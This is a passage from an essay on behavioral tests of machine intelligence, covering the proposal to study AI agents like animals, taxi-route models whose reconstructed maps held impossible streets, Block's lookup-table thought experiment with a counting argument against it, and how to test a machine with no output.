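We can use behavioral tests on a person, a Martian or a computer without knowing how any of them works. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study AI agents as other scientists study animals, by systematically changing their surroundings and watching what they do. They accept that failing to detect a capacity doesn't prove its absence, but they object that most tests record only whether an agent succeeded. Two negotiators who won the same discount, one by listening and the other by making threats, would get the same score.

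Van Duijn and colleagues describe models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly but did very badly when researchers introduced unusual detours. A map reconstructed from the models' predictions contained streets that couldn't exist. The ordinary test had made it look as if the models had learned the city's layout, and a better behavioral test showed that they hadn't.

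Block thought that no behavioral test could be conclusive. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Whatever the interrogator types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and gives the next line. It would pass the imitation game, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of all the replies. A critic replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behavior, not the nature of its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

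Block's example counts against the claim that intelligence consists in passing the test, but it does little to weaken passing as evidence of intelligence. An hour's typing might come to 3,000 words. If there were only two sensible choices for each word, the machine would need to store about 10⁹⁰³ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build it. A real machine may have memorized the answers to a familiar test, but not to every possible question, so success on varied and unfamiliar questions is strong evidence that it is working things out.

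Failure can also become strong evidence. Suppose a machine has a working screen, receives questions in a form it can use, has plenty of time, hasn't learned to deny the capacity, and still fails with every kind of prompt anyone can think of. Each precaution makes a capable machine less likely to fail, so *s* rises and the probability of thought falls.

The most useful way to test a machine with no output may be to attach a screen. Its answers would show what it can do with the screen, but not whether it was thinking before, because the first question might have started the process. A tester could get around this by giving the machine a long calculation before connecting the screen, then asking for the result as soon as the screen came on. If the correct answer appeared much faster than the machine could have calculated it from scratch, the machine must have done at least part of the calculation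 while it had no output.
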